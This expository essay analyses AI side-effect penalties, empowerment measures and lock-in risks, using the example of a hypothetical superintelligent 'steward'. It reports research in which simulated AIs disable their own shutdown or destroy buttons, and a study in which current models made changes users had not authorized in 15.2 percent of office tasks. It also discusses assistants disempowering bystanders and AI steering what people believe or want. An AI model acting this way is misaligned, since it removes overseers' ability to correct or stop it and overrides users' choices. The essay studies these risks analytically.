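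As with quasi-option value, a steward that already plans for later learning shouldn't also add the bonus. The bonus is for an AI whose objective leaves something out. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) make this point fairly directly in *Conservative Agency* when they loosely interpret their coefficient, λ, as the designer's belief about how far the task reward might be wrong.

### Reachable states and attainable utility

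The 2018 penalty works with states of the world instead of tasks. Let R(*x*; *y*) be how easily the AI can get from state *x* to state *y*, again measured as γ to the power of the number of steps. The penalty, called relative reachability, is the average over all *n* states *y* of what the AI has lost:

*d* = (1/*n*) × Σ*ᵧ* max(R(*b*; *y*) − R(*s*; *y*), 0).

The state *b* is a baseline, a version of the world against which the present one is compared. Averaging over many states makes the penalty larger for greater damage. A simpler penalty that depends only on whether the AI can return to the baseline is the same for breaking one vase as for a hundred, so an AI that has already broken one has no reason to avoid breaking the others.

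Turner and colleagues replace states with a set of other reward functions, which they can pick at random. If Q*ᵢ*(*a*) is the most the AI could still earn under reward function *i* after taking action *a*, and Q*ᵢ*(∅) is the same after doing nothing, the AI receives

*r* − λ × Σ*ᵢ* |Q*ᵢ*(*a*) − Q*ᵢ*(∅)| / Σ*ᵢ* Q*ᵢ*(∅).

Attainable utility preservation penalizes an AI for actions that change how well it could pursue other goals. In one small grid world, five random reward functions were enough to stop the AI from pushing a crate into a corner, even though none of them involved crates. Most goals are easier to reach in a world that isn't damaged, so protecting the AI's ability to reach a few arbitrary goals tends to protect its ability to reach the rest.

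The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalized only losses, an AI that was about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, since staying on makes it better at everything. A steward might also keep gathering power in the name of keeping options open.

The weight λ is hard to set here too. Turner and colleagues used 0.67 by default. As λ becomes small, the side effects return. When λ is above 1, the AI never finishes the task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which removes the AI's ability to do anything else and so incurs the maximum penalty. Success then earns 1 − λ, which is negative.

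All of these measures count what the AI can do. Suppose the steward imposes rule A, which only it can later repeal. It can still reach nearly every future it could reach before, so it incurs almost no penalty, even though nobody else can change the rule. A designer who wants to protect people's options therefore has to measure what people can do.

### Compared with what?

Krakovna and colleagues tested their bonus in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi rules out any later task that involves it, so an AI with the bonus takes the dish off the belt before the customer can reach it, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

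| What the AI gets a bonus for | Dishes taken from the customer | Vases broken | Boxes stuck, one-box task | Boxes stuck, two-box task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Later tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later tasks that would be possible anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are averages per run for an AI that computes the bonus exactly. When a neural network estimated the bonus instead, the AI took the dish in 64 percent of runs without the correction in the last row and in 5 percent with it. It also broke the vase 12 percent of the time. Estimating the bonus this way is the only practical method in larger worlds.

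A steward could interfere on a much larger scale. Suppose people argue for a century, choose B, and want to make it permanent. A steward with a bonus for open futures would consider only the loss of A, and might stop them. It could also prevent a religious community from making a vow that binds its members for life.

The correction in the last row compares the world with what would have happened if the AI had followed some default policy, such as doing nothing. In a world without chance events, the bonus for each later task becomes the smaller of how well the AI could do the task now and how well it could have done it under the default policy. The sushi would have been gone under that policy, so the AI gains nothing by saving it. Likewise, the steward loses nothing by letting people settle on B if they would have done so without it.

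But the same correction removes a steward's reason to prevent disasters. If a plague would kill everyone by default, every later task has a default value of 0, and the bonus is 0 whether or not the steward stops the plague. The designer could reward stabilizing the world as its own task, or make "keep the peace and settle nothing" the default. Either way, someone has to decide which losses the steward should prevent and which it should allow, a decision the formula was meant to avoid. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of default to later work.

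Other baselines have failures of their own:

| The AI compares the present with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | It resists every change, including the customer's dinner |
| The world if it had never acted | It saves a vase from a conveyor belt, collects the reward, then puts the vase back to be broken |
| The world if it had skipped only its last action | It opens a door, and has no reason to shut it before the wind knocks over a vase |

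The robot in the second row puts the vase back because the vase would have broken without the robot, so it is penalised for as long as the vase is whole. A steward with this baseline might prevent a war and then have a reason to start one. The third baseline avoids that problem, and both groups favoured it at first. But under the third baseline, the robot is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it shuts the door afterwards. By the next step the wind is part of the default, so shutting the door doesn't reduce the penalty. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues returned in their 2020 paper to comparing with a world in which the AI had followed the default from the beginning.

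### Measuring people's power

Empowerment is a measure of how much control someone has over what happens. One common version is

E = I(actions; later state),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing a person's actions tells us about the state that follows. If a person is equally likely to choose either of two actions, and each reliably leads to a different result, E is one bit. If both lead to the same result, it is zero. An AI can try to increase this number without knowing what the person wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing code. Its assistant fills in the longest stretch of text that is predictable enough, and leaves the unpredictable parts, which are usually the real design decisions, to the programmer. The threshold for "predictable enough" determines how much the assistant takes over.

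*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that an AI can wear down people's agency even if it is truthful, doesn't coerce them, and pursues what they intend. This is one argument for measuring control separately from satisfaction.

If a steward leaves A and B open and people reliably get the one they choose, they have one bit of empowerment. If the steward settles on A, they have none. The loss is one bit whether the wrong arrangement would be worth 40 or 99, but the price of keeping the choice is 18 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. All the information about the stakes therefore has to be in the coefficient that converts bits into value. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that empowerment counts how many states people can reach but not which ones, so an AI that broke a vase but saved some sushi could leave the total unchanged.

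It also matters whose empowerment the AI increases. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one simulated user in a small grid world that also contained a bystander. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and checked whether the bystander had less control than with an assistant that moved at random:

| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses control, if it maximizes the user's empowerment | Bystander loses control, if it infers and serves the user's goal |
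|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants that served a goal probably froze the bystander so often because its movements got in the way. Yang and colleagues suggest that the other assistants had less reason to freeze it, since they expected it to move at random. Some bystanders lost out through neglect. One began the game trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant never moved because the user had no reason to go there.

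These worlds have 25 squares and the measure looks only three steps ahead, so the percentages are weak evidence about real assistants. But the steward's choice between A and B has the same structure. Living people are the users, later generations are the bystanders, and giving everyone alive a share to sell may increase living people's control at the expense of later generations. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of both parties' empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward. The researchers gave both parties equal weight, and they note that there is no established correct answer.

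Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that contains nothing except human power. They define a person's power as

W = log₂ Σ V(*g*)^ζ,

where the sum covers every goal *g* the person might have, and V(*g*) is the chance that they would achieve it if they tried. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain results has one bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses has none. Unlike most versions of empowerment, the measure allows for people's mistakes. The AI then adds up 2^(−ξW) across people and tries to keep the total low, which gives the greatest weight to those with the least power.

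In their test, a robot shared a small grid with a person stuck behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version from axioms and works out how such an AI would behave in simple cases. For example, it would ask people to confirm their orders. If people give the wrong order 10 percent of the time and are fairly patient, the AI should ask for one confirmation, which cuts the chance of carrying out the wrong order to about 1 percent. More confirmations would make people wait longer for little extra safety.

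This objective needs no coefficient to weigh power against other goals, because power is its only goal. It still has to weigh one person's power against another's, and the exponent ξ determines how much one person may lose so that others can gain. With ξ = 1, which the 2025 experiment used, no gain to one other person who already has a choice between two things can justify taking away someone's last such choice, but gains to two people can. Protecting that choice against gains to eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33. Few people have intuitions about whether 1 or 33 is the right exponent, yet an AI with this objective would treat minorities very differently depending on which one its designers chose.

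An AI of this kind may also protect itself. In one of the 2026 examples, the robot can disable a button that pauses it and another that destroys it. For most settings, it disables the destroy button because people would permanently lose its help if they used it. It leaves the pause button working unless people are too likely to use the buttons or its help is too valuable. A steward's help is assumed to be enormous, so it might disable both buttons to preserve human power. That would also be interference, because it would take away people's option to get rid of the steward.

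### A margin for the steward's errors

Suppose a steward compares 100 possible arrangements for space. Their true values are spread around 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the steward's estimates have errors of the same size. The arrangement that looks best will seem worth about 95 on average but will really be worth about 78. An arrangement usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the steward has overestimated it. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. If waiting is reliably worth 85, a steward that trusts its estimates will settle on the top arrangement and lose about 7.

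A more intelligent steward can invent more arrangements, which gives it more chances to find one it badly overrates unless its estimates also improve. The same problem affects waiting if the steward picks the most promising of many plans for a long debate. But a bad choice of debate plan is often easier to correct, because the steward can usually still settle on an arrangement the next year.

The remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before making it. If the true gain from settling is normally distributed around zero with variance τ², and the estimate has an error variance of σ², then

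expected gain = estimated gain × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If waiting for a certain answer would lose 28, waiting is worth 72, and settling on A looks better by 10. The steward should expect to gain only 5 from settling on A if the two variances are equal, and only 2 if the error variance is four times the other.

The correction doesn't change the decision on its own, because 5 is still more than zero. It matters when the steward must also weigh something whose value it knows more accurately. If people's own say is worth 7, an uncorrected gain of 10 justifies settling, but a corrected gain of 5 does not. The correction also matters if the starting expectation is below zero. Someone who thinks permanent schemes usually turn out about 10 worse than waiting should treat an estimated gain of 10 as no gain.

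The steward makes only one settlement, so it can't learn the size of its errors from past ones. It could instead compare its predictions for thousands of reversible decisions, such as trade rules or local trials, with what happened. Its errors about a permanent rule for space are probably larger than that record would suggest. Once it has corrected its estimates for these errors, it shouldn't demand a further margin for them, because that would count them twice.

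Heitzig and Potham address a similar worry by having the AI choose better-looking actions more often but not always. The chance of choosing an action is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is its long-term value in bits. This limits the damage when an action only seems to empower people, but it is dangerous for permanent choices. With β = 5, as in the 2025 experiment, an AI picks an option that is one bit worse about 3 percent of the time. If settling were the worse option, an AI that faced this choice every year would have about a 79 percent chance of settling by accident within 50 years. If it had to choose settlement two years in a row before acting, the chance would fall to about 4 percent.

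### Written guidance and low variance

Developers also give their models instructions in ordinary language. In the October 27, 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It adds that controlling side effects can reduce the harm from mistakes. OpenAI's explanation of the document says that agents may have to fill in the details of a vague request "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude models to be helpful while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. Anthropic's summary of the constitution lists safety first, describing it as not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI "during the current phase of development".

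None of these passages specifies how much an AI should sacrifice to keep options open. They mostly concern who should decide. As in the off-switch game, asking a person first makes sense when the AI is unsure and the person is likely to know better. Because the passages use ordinary language, nobody has to list every state of the world or choose an exponent, but the model has to judge for itself what counts as a side effect.

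Current models often get this wrong. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of whether 11 leading models made changes the user hadn't authorized while doing 201 office tasks. They did so in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, but it was still 8.4 percent when the request was clear and the risk came from how the files or programs were connected. An evaluation that checked only whether the model finished the task would have missed these unauthorized changes.

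A developer might also tell an AI to accept a somewhat worse expected outcome in return for lower variance (less spread between possible results). In everyday work, this is much like keeping options open. An assistant that asks before deleting a folder gives up a little speed, avoids a rare disaster, and leaves the user free to decide.

Reducing variance can require a steward to give up options. Suppose it can permanently put half of the resources of space under arrangement A and half under B, and that value rises in proportion to the share under the right arrangement. The split is worth 70 whichever arrangement is right, so it has no variance. Waiting for a verdict that is right 80 percent of the time, with the usual loss of 5, is worth 95 if the verdict is right and 35 if it is wrong, for an average of 83 and a standard deviation of 24. A steward willing to give up more than about 0.54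 units of expected value to avoid each unit of standard deviation would choose the permanent split, even though waiting is worth 13 more on average and leaves every arrangement available.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty, so a steward rewarded for making the future more predictable is rewarded for something very close to lock-in. An instruction to prefer low variance would be safer if it applied only to acts that people could later reverse. For permanent acts, the steward would need a separate penalty for removing choices, which would apply even when it was certain of the result.

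## Checking whether the price captures lock-in

Any penalty for removing choices needs a size. The figure of 18 in the running example comes from a simple model in which a settlement lasts forever, people learn at a fixed rate, and a single number measures how good the outcome is. People who worry about lock-in often have something messier in mind, and the price captures some of their fears better than others:

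| The fear | Does the price capture it? | What the steward has to add |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong rule lasts forever | Yes | Nothing |
| A wrong rule lasts, but people might still undo it | After a change | The chance that they will undo it |
| A short hold on power grows into a long one | After a change | How that chance falls over time |
| Many small steps add up | After a change | The combined effect of the steps |
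| People stop learning | After a change | The steward's own effect on learning |
| The AI changes what people want | No | A choice of whose wishes count |
| A few people hold all the options | Partly | Weights for who holds them |
| Nobody can remove the steward | No | A comparison with a steward people can remove |

### Rules that people might undo

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill explains why he finds "lock-in" an awkward term. It suggests a state that nobody can leave, which excludes a dictatorship whose ruler could change course any day but never does. If it instead means that a society will very probably stay as it is, it excludes a society trapped in an endless cycle of boom and bust. It also excludes a world dominated by the United States or China if the dominant country's government changes beyond recognition over the centuries, even though it could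 still matter a great deal which country came to dominate.

MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and that change how good we should expect the future to be. *AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty. MacAskill considers this the best definition available, but says it doesn't sharply separate lock-in from weaker kinds of path-dependence.

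If lock-in means a state that lasts because those who would change it cannot, a dictator's regime counts as long as somebody under it objects. But MacAskill expects that a future dictator could design citizens who approve of the regime. It would then not count as lock-in, because nobody would want to change it. A steward can avoid this problem by estimating whether people will correct a wrong rule, rather than whether they could.

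Suppose there is a chance *r* that they will, soon enough to recover the whole 60 units that a wrong rule loses. Settling on A is then worth 82 + 18*r*, and the most the steward should give up to wait is

18(1 − *r*).

If *r* is 50 percent, the price is 9. If waiting loses 5, the steward should settle once *r* is above about 72 percent.

Changing a rule may not repair all the damage, though. MacAskill writes that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever receives them first could keep them indefinitely. Owners might trade or give away some of them, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first. Suppose people have an 80 percent chance of changing a wrong rule but would recover only half of the loss by changing it. The price is then 10.8, compared with 3.6 if they would recover everything.

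Later generations might also overturn a rule that was right. Let *w* be the chance that they do, and suppose a rule chosen after waiting would be just as easy to change as one chosen today. The price is then 18(1 − *r* − *w*). If *r* and *w* are both 50 percent, the price is zero, because the world ends up with the right arrangement half of the time whatever the steward chooses. The price is also zero if people always correct mistakes and never make new ones, but the future is then worth 100, compared with 70 in the first case. A low price therefore doesn't mean the future will go well.

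MacAskill's essay argues against the view that the effects of most of what we do will disappear in this way. He replies that constant change in the past is weak evidence of constant change in the future, just as a roulette ball bounces around the wheel but still ends up in one slot. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, and that most of this reduction won't come from human extinction or AI takeover.

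### Short holds on power that become long ones

Suppose the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders never need a plan for permanent rule, and they don't need the technology for it when they start.

The *r* in the price falls the longer a rule survives. If a wrong rule has a 10 percent chance of being overthrown in every decade, it has only about a 4 percent chance of surviving 300 years. If we count only survival beyond that point as permanent, the price is below 1. A second wrong rule has the same 10 percent chance in its first decade, but the chance then halves each time the period doubles, to 5 percent in the next 20 years, 2.5 percent in the next 40, and so on. The chance that anyone ever overturns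 this rule is only 19 percent, and the price is 14.6.

Nobody could tell the two rules apart by looking at their first decade. But if the second rule lasts 10 years, *r* has fallen to about 10 percent, and after 30 years it is about 5 percent. Most of the chance to correct the mistake comes at the start, when the rule still looks temporary.

Lock-in can come to cover more things as well as last longer. A group might at first only make sure that it stays in power, and later start making particular laws permanent. A temporary rule for the nearest asteroids could become entrenched in a similar way. Its beneficiaries would have fifty years to grow rich, and they might be the people best placed to renew the rule when it was due to lapse.

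MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that the same process could work for good. In one example, the country that leads in AI pauses development for a month. Its leaders can then see more clearly whether they need another month, and they have better AI advice when they decide. In another, a one-month convention on how to govern the world after AGI might adopt a constitution that lasts for a year and is then renegotiated. The deliberation could take months or thousands of years, depending on what people found they needed.

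A reader, Jacob Watts, objected in a comment that a series of increasingly long temporary constitutions also describes a world sliding into lock-in. He added that leaders who want power have the same motive in every round, while people who are deliberating may change their minds about whether to continue, so it's less clear why their pauses should keep getting longer.

Watts is right that length alone can't separate the good version from the bad one. A better test is whether each extension makes the next one harder to refuse. If a pause has a 30 percent chance of ending at its first review and the same chance at its tenth, the extensions haven't made it harder to end. If the chance has fallen to 3 percent, the steward should find out whether people have learned that they need more time or have lost the means to refuse.

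### Many small steps

Options can also disappear without anyone trying to hold on to power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen through steps that each look sensible, such as a company replacing some workers with cheaper AI, or a government replacing some officials. Economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people to work, take part and obey. As that dependence shrinks, voting and consumer choice also lose force. The three systems affect each other too, since money shapes politics and culture shapes both. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence in a way that is effectively irreversible, even if every AI does what its immediate user wants. People might grow richer for a long time while their share of influence shrank.

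Suppose there are twenty such steps, each with an independent 1 percent chance of becoming permanent. The chance that at least one becomes permanent is about 18 percent. A steward that ignored each small risk would overlook this combined risk, and would do the same with small risks to human control.

Charging each step its expected loss would prevent that mistake. If a permanent step loses 18, the charge for each step should be 0.18, and twenty charges come to 3.6, slightly more than the true expected loss of about 3.3. Pricing each step separately therefore works well enough if the steps don't affect one another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they do.

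Suppose the world has drifted into arrangement A, and people could correct a mistake by spending their money differently, changing public opinion, or voting. Each method has an independent 50 percent chance of working.

| Ways left to correct a mistake | Chance that at least one works | Expected loss from mistakes that last |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 2.25 |
| 2 | 75% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 9 |
| 0 | 0% | 18 |

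Now three organizations each consider a change that would bring a gain of 4 but disable one of the three ways. Each assumes that the other two will remain, so it expects a loss of 2.25 and goes ahead. Together they gain 12 and lose 15.75. A single decision maker that kept track of how many ways remained would have allowed the first change and refused the second.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains why there may be no such decision maker. Humanity has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives, so control at this scale means people's collective capacity to set and reset goals. Many local and often rational decisions to delegate can erode that capacity. The paper adds that humanity has been resilient because its many parts tended to fail for unrelated reasons. If the same few AI systems came to run shops, newspapers and elections, all three ways of correcting a mistake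 might fail together, even though nobody had disabled them. The chance of correction would then fall from 87.5 to 50 percent, and the expected loss would rise from 2.25 to 9.

A long stall in AI progress could interrupt the process and let people notice what they had lost, but it wouldn't remove the sunk costs, organizational routines and even small accidents that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes as making a choice hard to reverse. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it, so dependence on AI alone isn't enough. The 1 percent in the example should therefore be the chance that a step removes those means, which is usually much smaller than the chance that people come to rely on it.

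By assumption, a steward is powerful enough to watch all the steps at once. It would have to count its own steps too, including each new inspection or ban it introduces for good reasons.

### Advice that stops people learning

The price also depends on how accurately people will judge after the wait. This accuracy is fixed in the model, but a steward that advises everyone for a century could change it.

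*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how that might happen. A group of people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity, and each takes a noisy measurement in every round. People tell the AI what they believe. The AI combines their beliefs with its own measurements and announces the result, which people combine with their own measurements. They treat the announcement as independent evidence, although much of it came from them. So they count their measurements twice, become more confident, and pass that confidence back to the AI in the next round.

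Let N be the number of people plus the AI. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's reported belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means that they trust it as much as their own. A trip around the loop multiplies the recycled evidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this is at most 1, everyone eventually finds the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially and swamps the new measurements, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people and one AI, it is enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1. (The published theorem names people's private averages, which would always reach the truth. The argument only makes sense for the beliefs people hold after listening to the AI.)

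A group that settles on a wrong answer may be wrong by very little. By the model's formulas, a group of 100 just past the threshold, at 1.1, ends up about as accurate as 42 rounds of measurements would make it. If both weights are 0.5, a group of the same size learns almost nothing after the first two rounds. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so a large population doesn't necessarily cross the threshold. Fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion also make lock-in less likely.

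They then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people repeatedly consulted another copy of the model. This copy could see all their opinions, but they believed it was an expert. On four questions from a Reddit debating forum, including whether population decline is good for the young, opinions clustered near one extreme. But the simulations introduced no new facts, so nothing could have corrected the group.

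Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 838,000 conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website over roughly a year. They measured how varied the users' concepts were and looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a newer version of a model. For concepts about morality, politics and religion, diversity turned downward at all three switches they could study.

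The rest of the evidence is weaker. Over the whole year, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions came out, but only two were statistically significant. They say they can't rule out other causes and don't know why the drops occurred. People can also raise a narrower range of subjects with a chatbot without believing anything false.

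*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds a similar danger in a model of values rather than facts. When people and AI systems shape norms together, a population can converge on a consensus that is worse for most or all of its subgroups. The values a developer builds into an AI also make subcultures more alike, even if their members have little influence on one another. This effect would presumably be stronger for a steward with a single personality and eight billion listeners than for any chatbot.

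To include this in the price, the steward has to treat people's accuracy as something it affects. Suppose people would be right 80 percent of the time if it kept fairly quiet, but only 74 percent of the time if it advised everyone on everything. Waiting is then worth 83 if it keeps fairly quiet and 79.4 if it advises everyone, while settling is worth 82. A steward that gives the advice before calculating the price will find that it should settle at once. It would be settling the future because it had made people worse at thinking about it, when it could have chosen the quieter plan at the start.

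### When the AI changes what people want

If there are moral facts, a steward that changes people's wishes only makes those wishes a less accurate guide to what is right, which the previous calculation covers. But if the right arrangement is the one people would prefer on reflection, changing their wishes may change which arrangement is right.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with a man named Bob. An AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer, or leave him alone. Bob now wants never to see such material, even if he comes to like it. As a believer, he would always want to see it, even if he later stopped believing. They call a problem like this normatively ambiguous, meaning no plan is best according to every self the person might become.

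If the AI tries to satisfy whatever Bob wants at each moment, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one scores 100. Converting him is therefore worthwhile if the AI expects more than two rounds with him. If the AI sticks to Bob's initial wishes, it leaves him alone. But if he had started as a believer, it would keep feeding him conspiracy theories, and would pull him back in if he ever lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

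They compare eight standards, including Bob's final wishes, the wishes he would have had without the AI, and wishes that somebody has declared correct. Each standard either rewards influence that seems objectionable or makes the AI so cautious that it's of little use. One of the more cautious standards allows a plan only if every possible version of Bob likes it at least as much as having the AI do nothing, and in his case the only plan that passes is to do nothing.

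The running example has the same gap. Suppose the steward could raise the next generation to be content with whatever arrangement it imposed. Judged by that generation's wishes, settling on A would be worth 100, whatever they would have preferred with a different upbringing. Waiting could add nothing, so the price would be zero. If we instead judge by what people today would prefer on reflection, the price is still 18. We can use the model to calculate a price under either standard, but not to decide which standard to use.

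Carroll and colleagues show that the choice can't come from the numbers alone. If we keep Bob's scores but replace the conspiracy theories with a sport he dreads and would come to love, many people would want the AI to push him a little. They measure influence by comparison with an AI that does nothing, which makes sense for an app Bob could delete. But a steward that prevents wars and cures diseases shapes what everybody grows up wanting, whether or not it means to, so there is no uninfluenced population to compare against.

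Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do so. A steward could adopt a modest rule of never justifying a permanent act by approval that the act would produce. The rule would exclude raising a generation to love A but allow schools, since people can later reject much of what schools taught them.

### Who holds the options

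Suppose the steward bans claims on space for a century and then lets a single family choose between A and B. If the family chooses correctly, the result is worth 95, the same as if all of humanity had chosen. An expected value accounts for how good and how likely the outcomes are, but not for who was able to decide.

The price does reflect some of what people fear about concentrated power, because a small group may choose badly. MacAskill points out in his Forethought essay that a dictator leaves many futures open in principle, since he might give up power or reflect at length on what to do with it. But he wouldn't have to face anyone who disagreed with him, and the people most likely to become dictators are also more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. If the family would choose correctly only 75 percent of the time, waiting is worth 80, so the steward should settle instead.

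But many people would still object to the family's power even if the family always chose well, and the steward needs weights to count that objection. Heitzig and Potham require any measure of a population's power to improve when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, as long as the first remains at least as strong as the second. Suppose ten people can each choose between two things, which gives each of them one bit of power. If one person held all ten bits and the other nine held none, the plain total would still be 10. But in its simplest version, Heitzig and Potham's AI tries to keep the sum of 2^(−power) low. That sum is 5 when everyone has one bit and about 9 when one person has all ten.

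An AI with this objective would usually divide resources equally, but Heitzig and Potham note that it may prefer to concentrate them if power rises steeply enough with wealth. Power could rise that steeply in space if a single star system were nearly useless but a thousand gave their owner a great deal of choice. The formula also doesn't specify how much value the steward should give up to lower the sum from 9 to 5. Someone has to set that exchange rate, and people with a large share of the power have an interest in setting it low.

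The method of division can matter as much as the formal rule. MacAskill considers three ways to allocate star systems. Under "finders keepers", whoever is most powerful when the ships leave gets nearly everything. An auction favors whoever is richest at that moment. A principled scheme avoids both problems but may rest on bad principles. There might also be little time to decide, since he estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

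Yang and colleagues found in their grid worlds that an assistant's objective made more difference to bystanders when the assistant was more capable, because it was better at exploiting its opportunities. A weak AI with a crude measure of people's interests may do little harm to those the measure leaves out. With a steward, small mistakes in the measure's weights could determine who has any say at all.

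### A steward that nobody can remove

A steward that only keeps the peace still closes one option if people can't remove it. They may be free to choose between A and B, or to keep arguing for a thousand years, but they can't choose a world without a steward. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that the constitution of a world government could last an extremely long time if the government had AI support and no rival states. The same would be true of an AI that governed directly.

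The price includes none of this loss, because it compares waiting with settling and the steward is equally permanent in both cases. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) defines power in a way that does include it. The paper measures people's power by what they can guarantee for themselves whatever an AI does, much as the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary will. By that measure, people under a kind steward that nobody can remove have almost as little power as people under a cruel one.

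To calculate the loss, the steward has to compare itself with one that people could remove. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that it is flawed and will eventually impose something worth −100, and that waiting is otherwise worth 95. If nobody can remove it, the expected value is 0.95 × 95 − 0.05 × 100, or about 85.3. If people could remove it in time in half of the cases where it is flawed, and still get 95, the expected value would be about 90.1. The power to remove it is therefore worth nearly 5 units.

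The power to remove a steward is dangerous too. People might remove a good steward by mistake, or because a faction had deceived them, and a catastrophe worth 0 might follow. In this example, the power is worth having only if it adds less than about 5.4 percent to the total chance of such a catastrophe. A sincere steward could easily persuade itself that it adds more. MacAskill describes how natural this reasoning is for anyone in power, since giving up power risks letting somebody worse take over.

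A steward that people can remove at first may not stay removable. MacAskill notes that some tools that protect a society from catastrophe, such as widespread surveillance, also protect whoever controls them. After a century of peace, people may have no soldiers or epidemiologists of their own, so voting to dismiss the steward would be reckless even if the vote was free. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that formal authority can persist after effective influence has gone. A right of dismissal that nobody could safely use would be an example, and the chance that people will use it can fall in the same way as the chance of overturning a government that has reached escape velocity.

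Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could make an AI account for such dependence by forcing it to plan as if, at every step, there were a small chance that it would start acting at random or even working against people's power. An AI that planned this way would have a reason to keep people able to manage without it. A steward might train human inspectors for its own laboratories, or let people police one region for a year and see whether the peace held. If it did, people would have some evidence that they could safely dismiss the steward. If it didn't, the steward could step back in, and people would know what they still had to learn.
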